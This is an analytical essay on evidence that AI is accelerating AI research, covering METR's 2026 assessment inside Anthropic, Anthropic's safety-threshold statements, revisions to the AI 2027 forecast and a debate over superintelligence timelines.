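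METR recommends that companies ask about the value of the work instead of its speed, and that they ask managers, who may judge that value more soberly than the people doing the work. Outsiders can also examine the finished code. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long an experienced programmer without AI would need to reproduce each day's contributions to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, whose code is public. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This method doesn't depend on anyone's memory or enthusiasm, but it still counts the hours a task would have taken without AI, even if no one would have thought it worth doing by hand.

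## METR's 2026 investigation inside Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic opened its internal records to a team from METR, which until then had mostly tested the company's models and reviewed its reports. According to Mowshowitz, the team did not expect to find substantial acceleration. Eleven weeks later, most of its members believed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether insiders know better, because outsiders saw the insiders' data, and the outsiders' beliefs before and after are roughly known. It is crude, since it covered one company and had no control group, and most of the important evidence is still secret.

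### The terms of access

METR's team put in the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff between August 12 and October 29, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, employee surveys, and how much computing power went into each kind of training. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would score.

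Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though Brinsa reports that it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and didn't use them, so its evaluators had much of a senior employee's data but no daily experience of working with the newest model.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR's need for AI companies' goodwill to be let in again may be a bigger worry than the free tokens. But in May METR called the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report inadequate, and Anthropic still invited it back three months later.

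Anthropic's right to redact mattered more than the money. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether any finding depended heavily on it. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but took out most of the evidence behind them. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

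A smaller METR project from the same autumn had stricter formal terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. An evaluator with deeper access learns more of what a company has a commercial reason to hide, so deeper access doesn't necessarily mean that the public learns more.

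### Comparing two slopes

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. A multiple of 1.3 would mean that the models made about 16 months of progress at the old pace in the year to October 2026, while a multiple of 3 would mean three years of progress.

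The published part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines, one before a chosen date and one after. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first. For example, if the index rose 14 points a year before October 2025 and 26.6 points in the following year, the ratio would be 26.6/14 = 1.9.

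METR estimates that ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval allows for noise in the scores but assumes that METR set up the analysis correctly, while the wider range shows how much the answer depends on the set-up. Anthropic's own estimates in the spring had ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending only on which model the second line started from. Neither of METR's ranges includes a slowdown, but a ratio of 1.1 would be very hard to distinguish from no change.

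METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 excludes 1.1. Presumably the redacted evidence made the team more confident that something had changed than the index alone would have.

### Why unreleased models change the picture

The unreleased models raised the estimated ratio only from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for one of its small Haiku models, to 1.9. Mowshowitz nevertheless argues that they rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. He never believed that explanation but concedes that it was a valid reading of the data from the public models alone.

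Such a small change in the ratio can matter a lot because a jump and a steeper slope look alike at first. Suppose the index has been rising 14 points a year. In one case, it jumps 7 points at month six and then returns to its old pace. In the other, its pace doubles at the start and stays doubled.

| Months since the change | Points gained at the old pace | With one 7-point jump at month six | At twice the old pace |
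|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 12 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| 18 | 21 | 28 | 42 |
| 24 | 28 | 35 | 56 |

The two cases are identical at month six, and at month twelve a simple comparison with the old pace still makes the single jump look like a 1.5-fold acceleration. Only models that arrive after the jump can distinguish the two cases, and in the autumn of 2026 several of those models existed only inside Anthropic. Outsiders who wait for public releases will get the same evidence later.

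METR plotted each unreleased model at the date when most Anthropic employees could start using it. If an analyst dated released models by their public launch and unreleased ones by their first internal use, the newest points would sit a month or two too far to the left, and the second line would look steeper than it should.

### Anthropic alone or the whole industry

When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rivals' scores would then overstate their models' abilities, and Anthropic's own trend would be a better guide to real progress than one that includes them.

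Both figures may also be right. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors, either because it uses AI better in its research or because it was catching up. The comparison is slightly uneven in any case, because METR looked inside only Anthropic, so the combined data presumably lack the newest unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's figure of 1.9 is the better one for judging whether the feedback loop is running at the company where the evidence is best. Forecasts of when AI in general will reach some level should give more weight to 1.4, which amounts to about 17 months of progress at the old rate in a year.

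### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation for the acceleration, that Anthropic's training runs had been growing faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of it in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgement.

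"80% of the acceleration" means slightly different things depending on whether the causes add or multiply. If progress is running at 2 times the old rate and the causes add, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, so AI alone would have given 1.8 times the old rate. If the causes multiply, AI alone would have given 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. This is close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI at Anthropic in late 2026. With METR's low figure of 1.3, AI alone would have given about 1.2 times the old rate either way.

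Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version, asks how productive researchers would have to be for the estimate to make sense. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), capability is the product of two things, training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. Growth rates of a product add up. So if efficiency grows at a rate m and compute at a rate c, capability grows at m + c. To double the total while compute keeps its old pace, efficiency must grow at

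2(m + c) − c = 2m + c

which is 2 + c/m times its old rate. If compute had been growing half as fast as efficiency, that is 2.5 times, and if they had been growing equally fast, it is 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates the required uplift at very roughly 10 times.

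That is far above what anyone outside had estimated from earlier evidence. Thomas Kwa's central estimate of the uplift for Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.5. On Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 2.5 makes discoveries only √2.5 ≈ 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Either the uplift rose very quickly after the spring, or labour matters more than Cotra assumes, or METR's estimate is too high. Under the formula Kwa borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt, an uplift of only 3.5 is enough for a doubling. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of 12 with the internal models, which fits Cotra's answer, but such self-reports have a poor record.

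The speed-up apparently comes from people working with AI, since METR says AI can't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. METR found no bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted most of that analysis too.

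### What Anthropic had said about a factor of two

Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates all year, and they rose as the year went on.

| When in 2026 | Where | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| April | Statement with Mythos Preview | AI well short of doubling the pace of progress |
| August | Public risk report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private risk report | Central estimate just below 2 |
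| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Early November | Filing for its stock market listing | "May imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |

The private August report said that the true figure could be above 2, but that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which supports the public statement. But when METR calculated the figure for one of the main measures in that report, it got 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

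Nobody can measure research progress well enough to separate 1.97 from 2. The difference mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has a threshold at 2. As Cotra summarises the July version, Anthropic meets the threshold once it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this threshold among the things the company changed since its previous report.

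METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR still agreed with the company that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If METR's central estimate is right, that seems correct under the policy's wording. METR attributes a factor of 1.7 or 1.8 to AI alone, but the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, and 80% surely qualifies.

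Anthropic's formal statement understated its progress, as its February staff survey probably had, though people usually suspect AI companies of exaggerating. In both cases, a higher figure would have had consequences under the company's own safety policy. A chief executive's essay has no such consequences, and in September Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster.

### What outsiders had expected

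Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who studies this question closely, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR now says it would not be surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3, so Greenblatt could still turn out to be about right. But METR's central estimate of the extra progress due to AI itself is 0.7 or 0.8, roughly two to five times the 0.15 to 0.3 that Greenblatt expected.

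METR's staff had disagreed in July over Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift. But METR had pointed out in May that research could speed up a great deal before AI did all of it, so the team at least knew this was possible.

Their change of mind is better evidence than agreement from people who already expected fast progress, because it probably took something fairly persuasive to change their minds. But the test wasn't blind, since Amodei published his warning about the pace of progress on September 12, in the middle of the project, and the people METR interviewed worked for him. The team still disagreed somewhat at the end, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

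Outsiders who read only the published version also changed their views. Cotra calls it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and several forecasters shortened their timelines. They were relying mainly on METR's word, since they couldn't see the evidence that had persuaded METR.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The report's obvious weakness is its redactions. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but nobody else can repeat the analysis or find mistakes in the missing parts. Mowshowitz thinks METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but readers can't check it. He also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone else see the full report.

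A company that controls what evaluators see could also mislead them by choosing which records to show. Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever, and signs of rapid progress might please investors. But METR's findings made Anthropic's August report look evasive and suggested that the company had crossed one of its own safety thresholds, so it seems less likely that Anthropic chose the records to shape the result in its favor.

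A more serious worry is that the estimate covers only work that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that messier work may not have sped up in the same way. Companies can most easily train models on tasks with a clear answer, so progress on those tasks could become twice as fast while models' judgement about what to research improved at its old pace. If that judgement is what limits research, the doubling will matter less for the feedback loop. One reply is that if AI caused most of the acceleration, it must already be helping with real research, which is messy. But this reply depends on the 80% figure, which is a guess based on redacted evidence.

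The cause is also hard to establish from one company in one year. Ruling out faster growth in training compute still leaves other explanations, such as a good new training method that people found without much help from AI. If Anthropic was still benefiting from such a method in 2026, progress would slow again once those gains ran out. A similar investigation at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would help, since two companies are less likely to have that kind of luck in the same year.

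### Whether the insiders had been right

If METR's estimate is correct, Anthropic's private figure in August was much closer to the truth than Greenblatt's expectation for the year. This is a fairly narrow success, because Anthropic's staff were estimating how fast their own company was moving at the time, with the data available to them, which is much easier than forecasting 2028.

Public data had lagged only slightly. Outsiders could not have plotted the unreleased models, which settled the argument about a one-off jump. But Anthropic had already published the ratio of 1.7 and, six weeks before METR's assessment, the estimate of at least 1.5. Anyone who had accepted both numbers would have found METR's central estimate only moderately surprising.

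Mowshowitz therefore blames the outsiders. People with inside information had been saying loudly that progress was fast and timelines were short, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone expected the information itself to look different. This criticism is mostly fair for the autumn but less fair for the spring, when Anthropic was still saying that AI fell well short of doubling its pace. An outsider who fully believed Anthropic then would have expected only a modest acceleration.

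Outsiders also had good reasons to discount what a company says about itself, particularly just before it sells shares. Those who wanted confirmation from an evaluator not paid by Anthropic had it less than two months after Amodei's September essay. Outsiders could wait much longer for confirmation if a company lets no evaluators in.

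## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for automated AI research to 2027. Its best-known scenario, AI 2027, had given the same year nineteen months earlier. In between, the group moved its forecast later and then earlier again. It published its reasons each time, so its record shows why it changed a detailed forecast and by how much.

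### What the scenario predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but they are unreliable and few people use them. Meanwhile, specialised coding agents start to change programmers' work. By late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's biggest datacentres to train a model with 200 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Coding automation arrives in early 2026, and during 2027 OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they race on.

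Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before. The other four authors were outsiders, including Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and the blogger Scott Alexander.

The title misled many readers about the forecast date. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", or roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

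Even as a most likely date, 2027 may have been too early, because the team wrote the scenario one period at a time. One reader pointed out that repeatedly choosing the most likely next step underestimates the total time. For example, suppose each of five steps most likely takes 4 months but takes 6 on average, because some steps overrun badly. The most likely times add up to 20 months, but with a standard lopsided distribution (a gamma distribution), the most likely total is 28 months.

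### The forecast Kokotajlo made before joining OpenAI

Kokotajlo had published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. He had meant to continue it all the way to AGI but stopped at 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that it got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. More than a year before ChatGPT, it predicted that models would reason in written steps, that companies would spend more computing power on each answer, and that there would be $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo afterwards, according to Writing About Our Generation's *An Intelligence Explosion*.

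So Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI can't explain the accuracy of his 2021 forecast, though the forecast may have helped him get the job. By April 2025, his inside knowledge was about a year old, and employees seem to have a head start of only a few months.

Kokotajlo is only one forecaster, though, and people now read him because his 2021 forecast did well. His own team also compiled the list of its successes. One acknowledged miss is that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. Kokotajlo has also said that *AI 2027* felt more speculative to write. The 2021 forecast extended fairly ordinary trends for five years, while *AI 2027* does this for about two years before the intelligence explosion begins. Success at extending ordinary trends is only modest evidence of skill at forecasting an intelligence explosion.

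### Grading the first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each quantity they estimated a pace, where 1 means that it changed as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that in October, after six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

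| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
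| Uplift in AI software research | Rising through 2025 | Far behind |

Revenue was slightly above the AI 2027 forecast at first and later exceeded it by more. The published graph of the time horizon forecast contained an error. Progress matched the curve the model should have produced, but was only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted. Most of the predictions about events were accurate, including the prediction that personal assistants would be unreliable.

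Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure was about 65%, which they calculated by first averaging the predictions within each category. Treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they think this is a worse guide. In July they revised the 65% to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and the scenario ends in December 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start around December 2027 and the scenario would end in spring 2029. At 84%, the period from takeoff to the end would run from about May 2027 to June 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

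An average can also hide a low result for uplift, which matters most because it is the closest of these measures to the feedback loop that the scenario is about. By the group's own estimate, uplift was only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. By August the group had also marked parts of the mid-2026 chapter as misses. The scenario said China would merge its AI projects, which had not happened, and the group's largest error was on its survey measure of how much the public cared about AI.

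Naam objects to the time horizon comparison itself. At 80% success, the task lengths in the scenario are 111 times those OpenAI reports for its own research work and 114 times those Google reports. Company research is messier than METR's tasks, so a model could keep pace with the scenario by METR's measure while being far behind it by Naam's. The scenario eventually requires AI to do this messier work.

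### titotal's critique of the original model

The dates rested partly on modeling that Lifland led. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One method extended METR's time horizon trend until it reached that level. This method gave a 45% weight to a trend in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

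In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique calling the model bad. titotal argued that the authors had barely justified the accelerating curve, and that many other curves fit the same few data points but lead to very different futures. When run backwards, the model also matched past progress poorly. titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little theory or testing behind it.

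The forecasters agreed with titotal's point about the many curves and conceded that the model's poor match to past data came largely from a bug in their code. Fixing the main error titotal found moved the median about nine months later. They also fixed errors found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small changes. Together, these revisions moved the median date for a superhuman coder, under Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500.

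The forecasters kept the accelerating curve and now think that 45% was too low. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. This is a good argument that the trend must bend upward at some point if AI is ever to become that capable. But a timeline depends on when the bend comes, and the argument doesn't show whether that is 2027 or 2040.

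The authors replied that people can't avoid assuming some timeline when they make life decisions. Someone who starts law school is betting that the degree will still be worthwhile, even if they never write down a probability. That seems right, but it is a better argument for having a rough forecast than for trusting this model. A 27-month shift from fixing errors supports titotal's view that the published median deserved little trust.

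### Later, then earlier

In December 2025 the group replaced its original model with the AI Futures Model, which runs many simulations with different guesses for the uncertain quantities. In the model, AI first automates coding, so a company can set up experiments faster. AI then improves at research taste until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). After that, progress keeps accelerating if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

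The new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old model's. The authors attributed the change more to better modelling than to new data. They said the main reason was that they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
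| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR, a harder milestone than AC | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The April revision had clearer causes. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited METR's faster trend, newly tested models, and Claude Code's annualised revenue, which passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research would come sooner than the group expected.

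A simple exponential shows roughly how much each change shortened the forecast. The longest 80% time horizon that April was 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching a one-year horizon takes log2(2,000/1.5) ≈ 10.4 doublings. That is 57 months at the group's old doubling time of 5.5 months, but 42 months at Kokotajlo's new estimate of 4. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon required for AC from three years to one, which saves another 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months. METR's data supported the faster doubling time, but he lowered the requirement on a judgement of how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was.

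In August the authors added two other ways to date AC, and called the overall change slight. One extrapolates revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's guesses were a coding uplift of 2 today, 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log2(19/1) × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives May 2028. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But Lifland and colleagues note that Kokotajlo considered an uplift of 1.04 a rough lower bound. Starting there, the same formula gives 44 months, or spring 2030. The agreement between methods is also weaker than it looks, because the authors chose the inputs by judgement and already knew roughly what dates they expected. They said that they tried not to look at the results first, and that unconscious bias was still possible.

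### From METR's figures to a 1.7-fold acceleration

The November update uses a 1.7-fold speed-up. This figure follows from METR's estimates that the pace doubled and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, if the effects of the different causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Starting from the measured ratio of 1.9 instead of 2 also gives 1.7 after rounding, but the top of METR's range would give 2.4.

To find when the scenario reaches the same speed, the authors ran their model with settings that roughly reproduce *AI 2027*. That run reaches 1.7 in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. Real progress therefore reached 1.7 five months ahead of the scenario, although uplift had been the item furthest behind schedule in February. Part of that reversal comes from a change in source, because the February figure was the authors' own estimate and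 the November figure was METR's.

In August, even the boldest version of the model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A speed-up of 1.7 requires much more than 1.7 times the usual research labour. On Cotra's assumptions, if algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally, algorithms must improve 2 × 1.7 − 1 = 2.4 times as fast as usual. That takes 2.4², or nearly 6, times as much research labour. Kokotajlo's August guesses implied a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by November, and coding is only part of research.

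The AI Futures Model is more complicated than this, but its experiments also have to wait for chips. A simulation usually reaches 1.7 so early only if its AI also chooses experiments well, and few of the August simulations had such AI.

### What each extrapolation gives

Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
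| Research taste, improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | Some time in 2027 |
| Employees' self-reported uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The research taste method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The capability index's earlier date assumes that AI did almost none of the research a year ago, while its later date assumes that employees' self-reports are accurate. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI research can keep accelerating without more chips.

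The earliest date has the weakest support. It comes from discarding every simulation that contradicts METR's estimate, which removes at least 96% of them under Kokotajlo's settings. The remaining simulations may be the correct ones. But when almost all of a model's simulations are wrong, its structure may be wrong too, and the rest may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

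The evidence on that point is mixed. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks that a computer can check. But the models failed to design useful evaluations for METR, a task closer to real research. Adding a second condition, that AI's speed-up was 1.2 in May, also moves the model's forecast date later, because most of the simulations that met the first condition had a higher speed-up by then.

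The simpler methods don't depend on those simulations, but almost all of them rely on data from one company. Several also leave out any further acceleration from AI, so their forecasts could be too late. After weighing everything, all the authors expected SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

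### Objections to the November forecast

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with what people concluded from them. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, experimental computing power at twice its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI.

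This gap is serious, but doubling the computing power for experiments wouldn't close it. If progress is twice as fast and extra experiments explain a factor of 1.24, a factor of about 1.6 (2/1.24) remains for AI and everything else. AI's contribution would fall below 1.7, though perhaps not by much. If METR's overall estimate is also too high, the two corrections compound.

An uplift of 7 would produce a speed-up of about 1.6, but on Tadepalli's assumptions it would also mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to keep the newest models. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI,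 so this estimate leaves out the uplift from GPT-5.2 itself. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not much higher.

The forecast for TED-AI also assumes that skill at AI research would soon carry over to other fields. Tadepalli notes that METR's study of whether AI speeds up AI research is no evidence that an automated researcher would soon master law, medicine or management. Many people with long timelines doubt that it would, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. The forecasters themselves had called their model's translation from research skill to general ability very rough. An author who gives TED-AI a 65% chance before 2028 must give SAR at least as high a chance, and must also expect TED-AI to follow SAR within months.

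Mowshowitz thinks the change was in the right direction, but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which is close to the authors' view.

### Responsive to evidence, or able to fit anything

Forecasters should change their dates when new evidence arrives, so the number of revisions is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. The authors moved their dates in both directions, explained why, and paid people who found their mistakes. Large jumps can also be reasonable. Lifland's August forecast gave AC a 10% chance by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, which implies about 18% by the end of 2027. If that forecast was well calibrated, the chance that his probability for the end of 2027 would ever rise to 50% was at most 0.18/0.5, or 36%. It reached 50% within three months, which was unlikely but doesn't discredit the August forecast.

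On a less flattering reading, the model can produce almost any date. Correcting errors moved its forecast by 27 months, and lowering one input to a value Kokotajlo thought barely possible moves the simple uplift estimate by almost two years. In August, Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles for AC were June 2027 and October 2070, a range so wide that hardly any outcome could refute the forecast. Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people updated so much more readily towards short timelines than away from them, though the AI Futures Project's own dates had moved later for most of 2025.

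Both views are partly right. The model did make a testable near-term forecast, giving a definite probability for November 2026, and it was badly wrong. The group looked for the reason and reached no strong conclusion. The long-range dates are much less definite, and their return to 2027 shouldn't count as confirmation of the original model. That model's August 2027 date came from faulty code, and the corrected date, November 2029, now looks less accurate than the original. If METR is right, the December 2025 revision moved in the wrong direction for a related reason, because it assumed AI would help less before coding was fully automated.

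Across these revisions, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave earlier dates than Lifland, the top-ranked outside forecaster. If SAR arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo will have been closer throughout. That would be evidence for Kokotajlo's judgement, which already looked good in 2021, but only weak evidence that inside information helps, since Kokotajlo left OpenAI before making any of the forecasts in the table. The private data that finally led both to forecast 2027 came from METR's visit to Anthropic.

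## The dispute over whether the rapid phase begins before 2029

METR's assessment persuaded Kokotajlo and Lifland that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. Other careful people read the same public version and were much less sure. On November 27, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. (In Erdil's own words it was 10% to 20% over the next three years, which is slightly lower for a slightly longer period.)

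Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought the difference between their forecasts wasn't huge, and the arithmetic supports this. Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, 50%, is even odds. Evidence four times as likely if an early explosion is coming as if it isn't would move someone from the first to the second.

### Who expects what

Several other people published their views in the two weeks before the debate. Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, used to lead alignment at OpenAI, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. Mowshowitz says in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for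 the timing.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

The philosopher Dan Williams takes the other side in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He doubts three linked claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives.

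| Who | Milestone | Date and probability | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 by November 2027 | On OpenAI's board, former OpenAI employee |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Former OpenAI employee |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Google DeepMind employee |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | Same |
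| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Blogger |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Podcaster |
| Williams | Superintelligence within a few years | Sceptical | Philosopher |

Some of these forecasts are closer than they look. If Christiano's one-in-three chance stayed the same from year to year, the cumulative probability would reach about 58% by the end of 2028, near Kokotajlo's figure. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by then if nobody slows down. Erdil's two numbers are compatible if he sees a modest chance of a quick explosion and otherwise expects a long climb through the 2030s and beyond.

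The only person in the table who works at a frontier AI company gives the lowest number for 2029. Kokotajlo once worked at OpenAI, but in Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* he says he did policy research, which meant thinking about how to prepare for AGI. Neither man's position seems to come from his employer, since Kokotajlo expected fast progress before he joined OpenAI and Erdil doubted it before he joined Google DeepMind. When Patel interviewed him in 2025, Erdil had been helping to run Epoch AI, was starting a company to automate work, and thought AGI was about three decades away.

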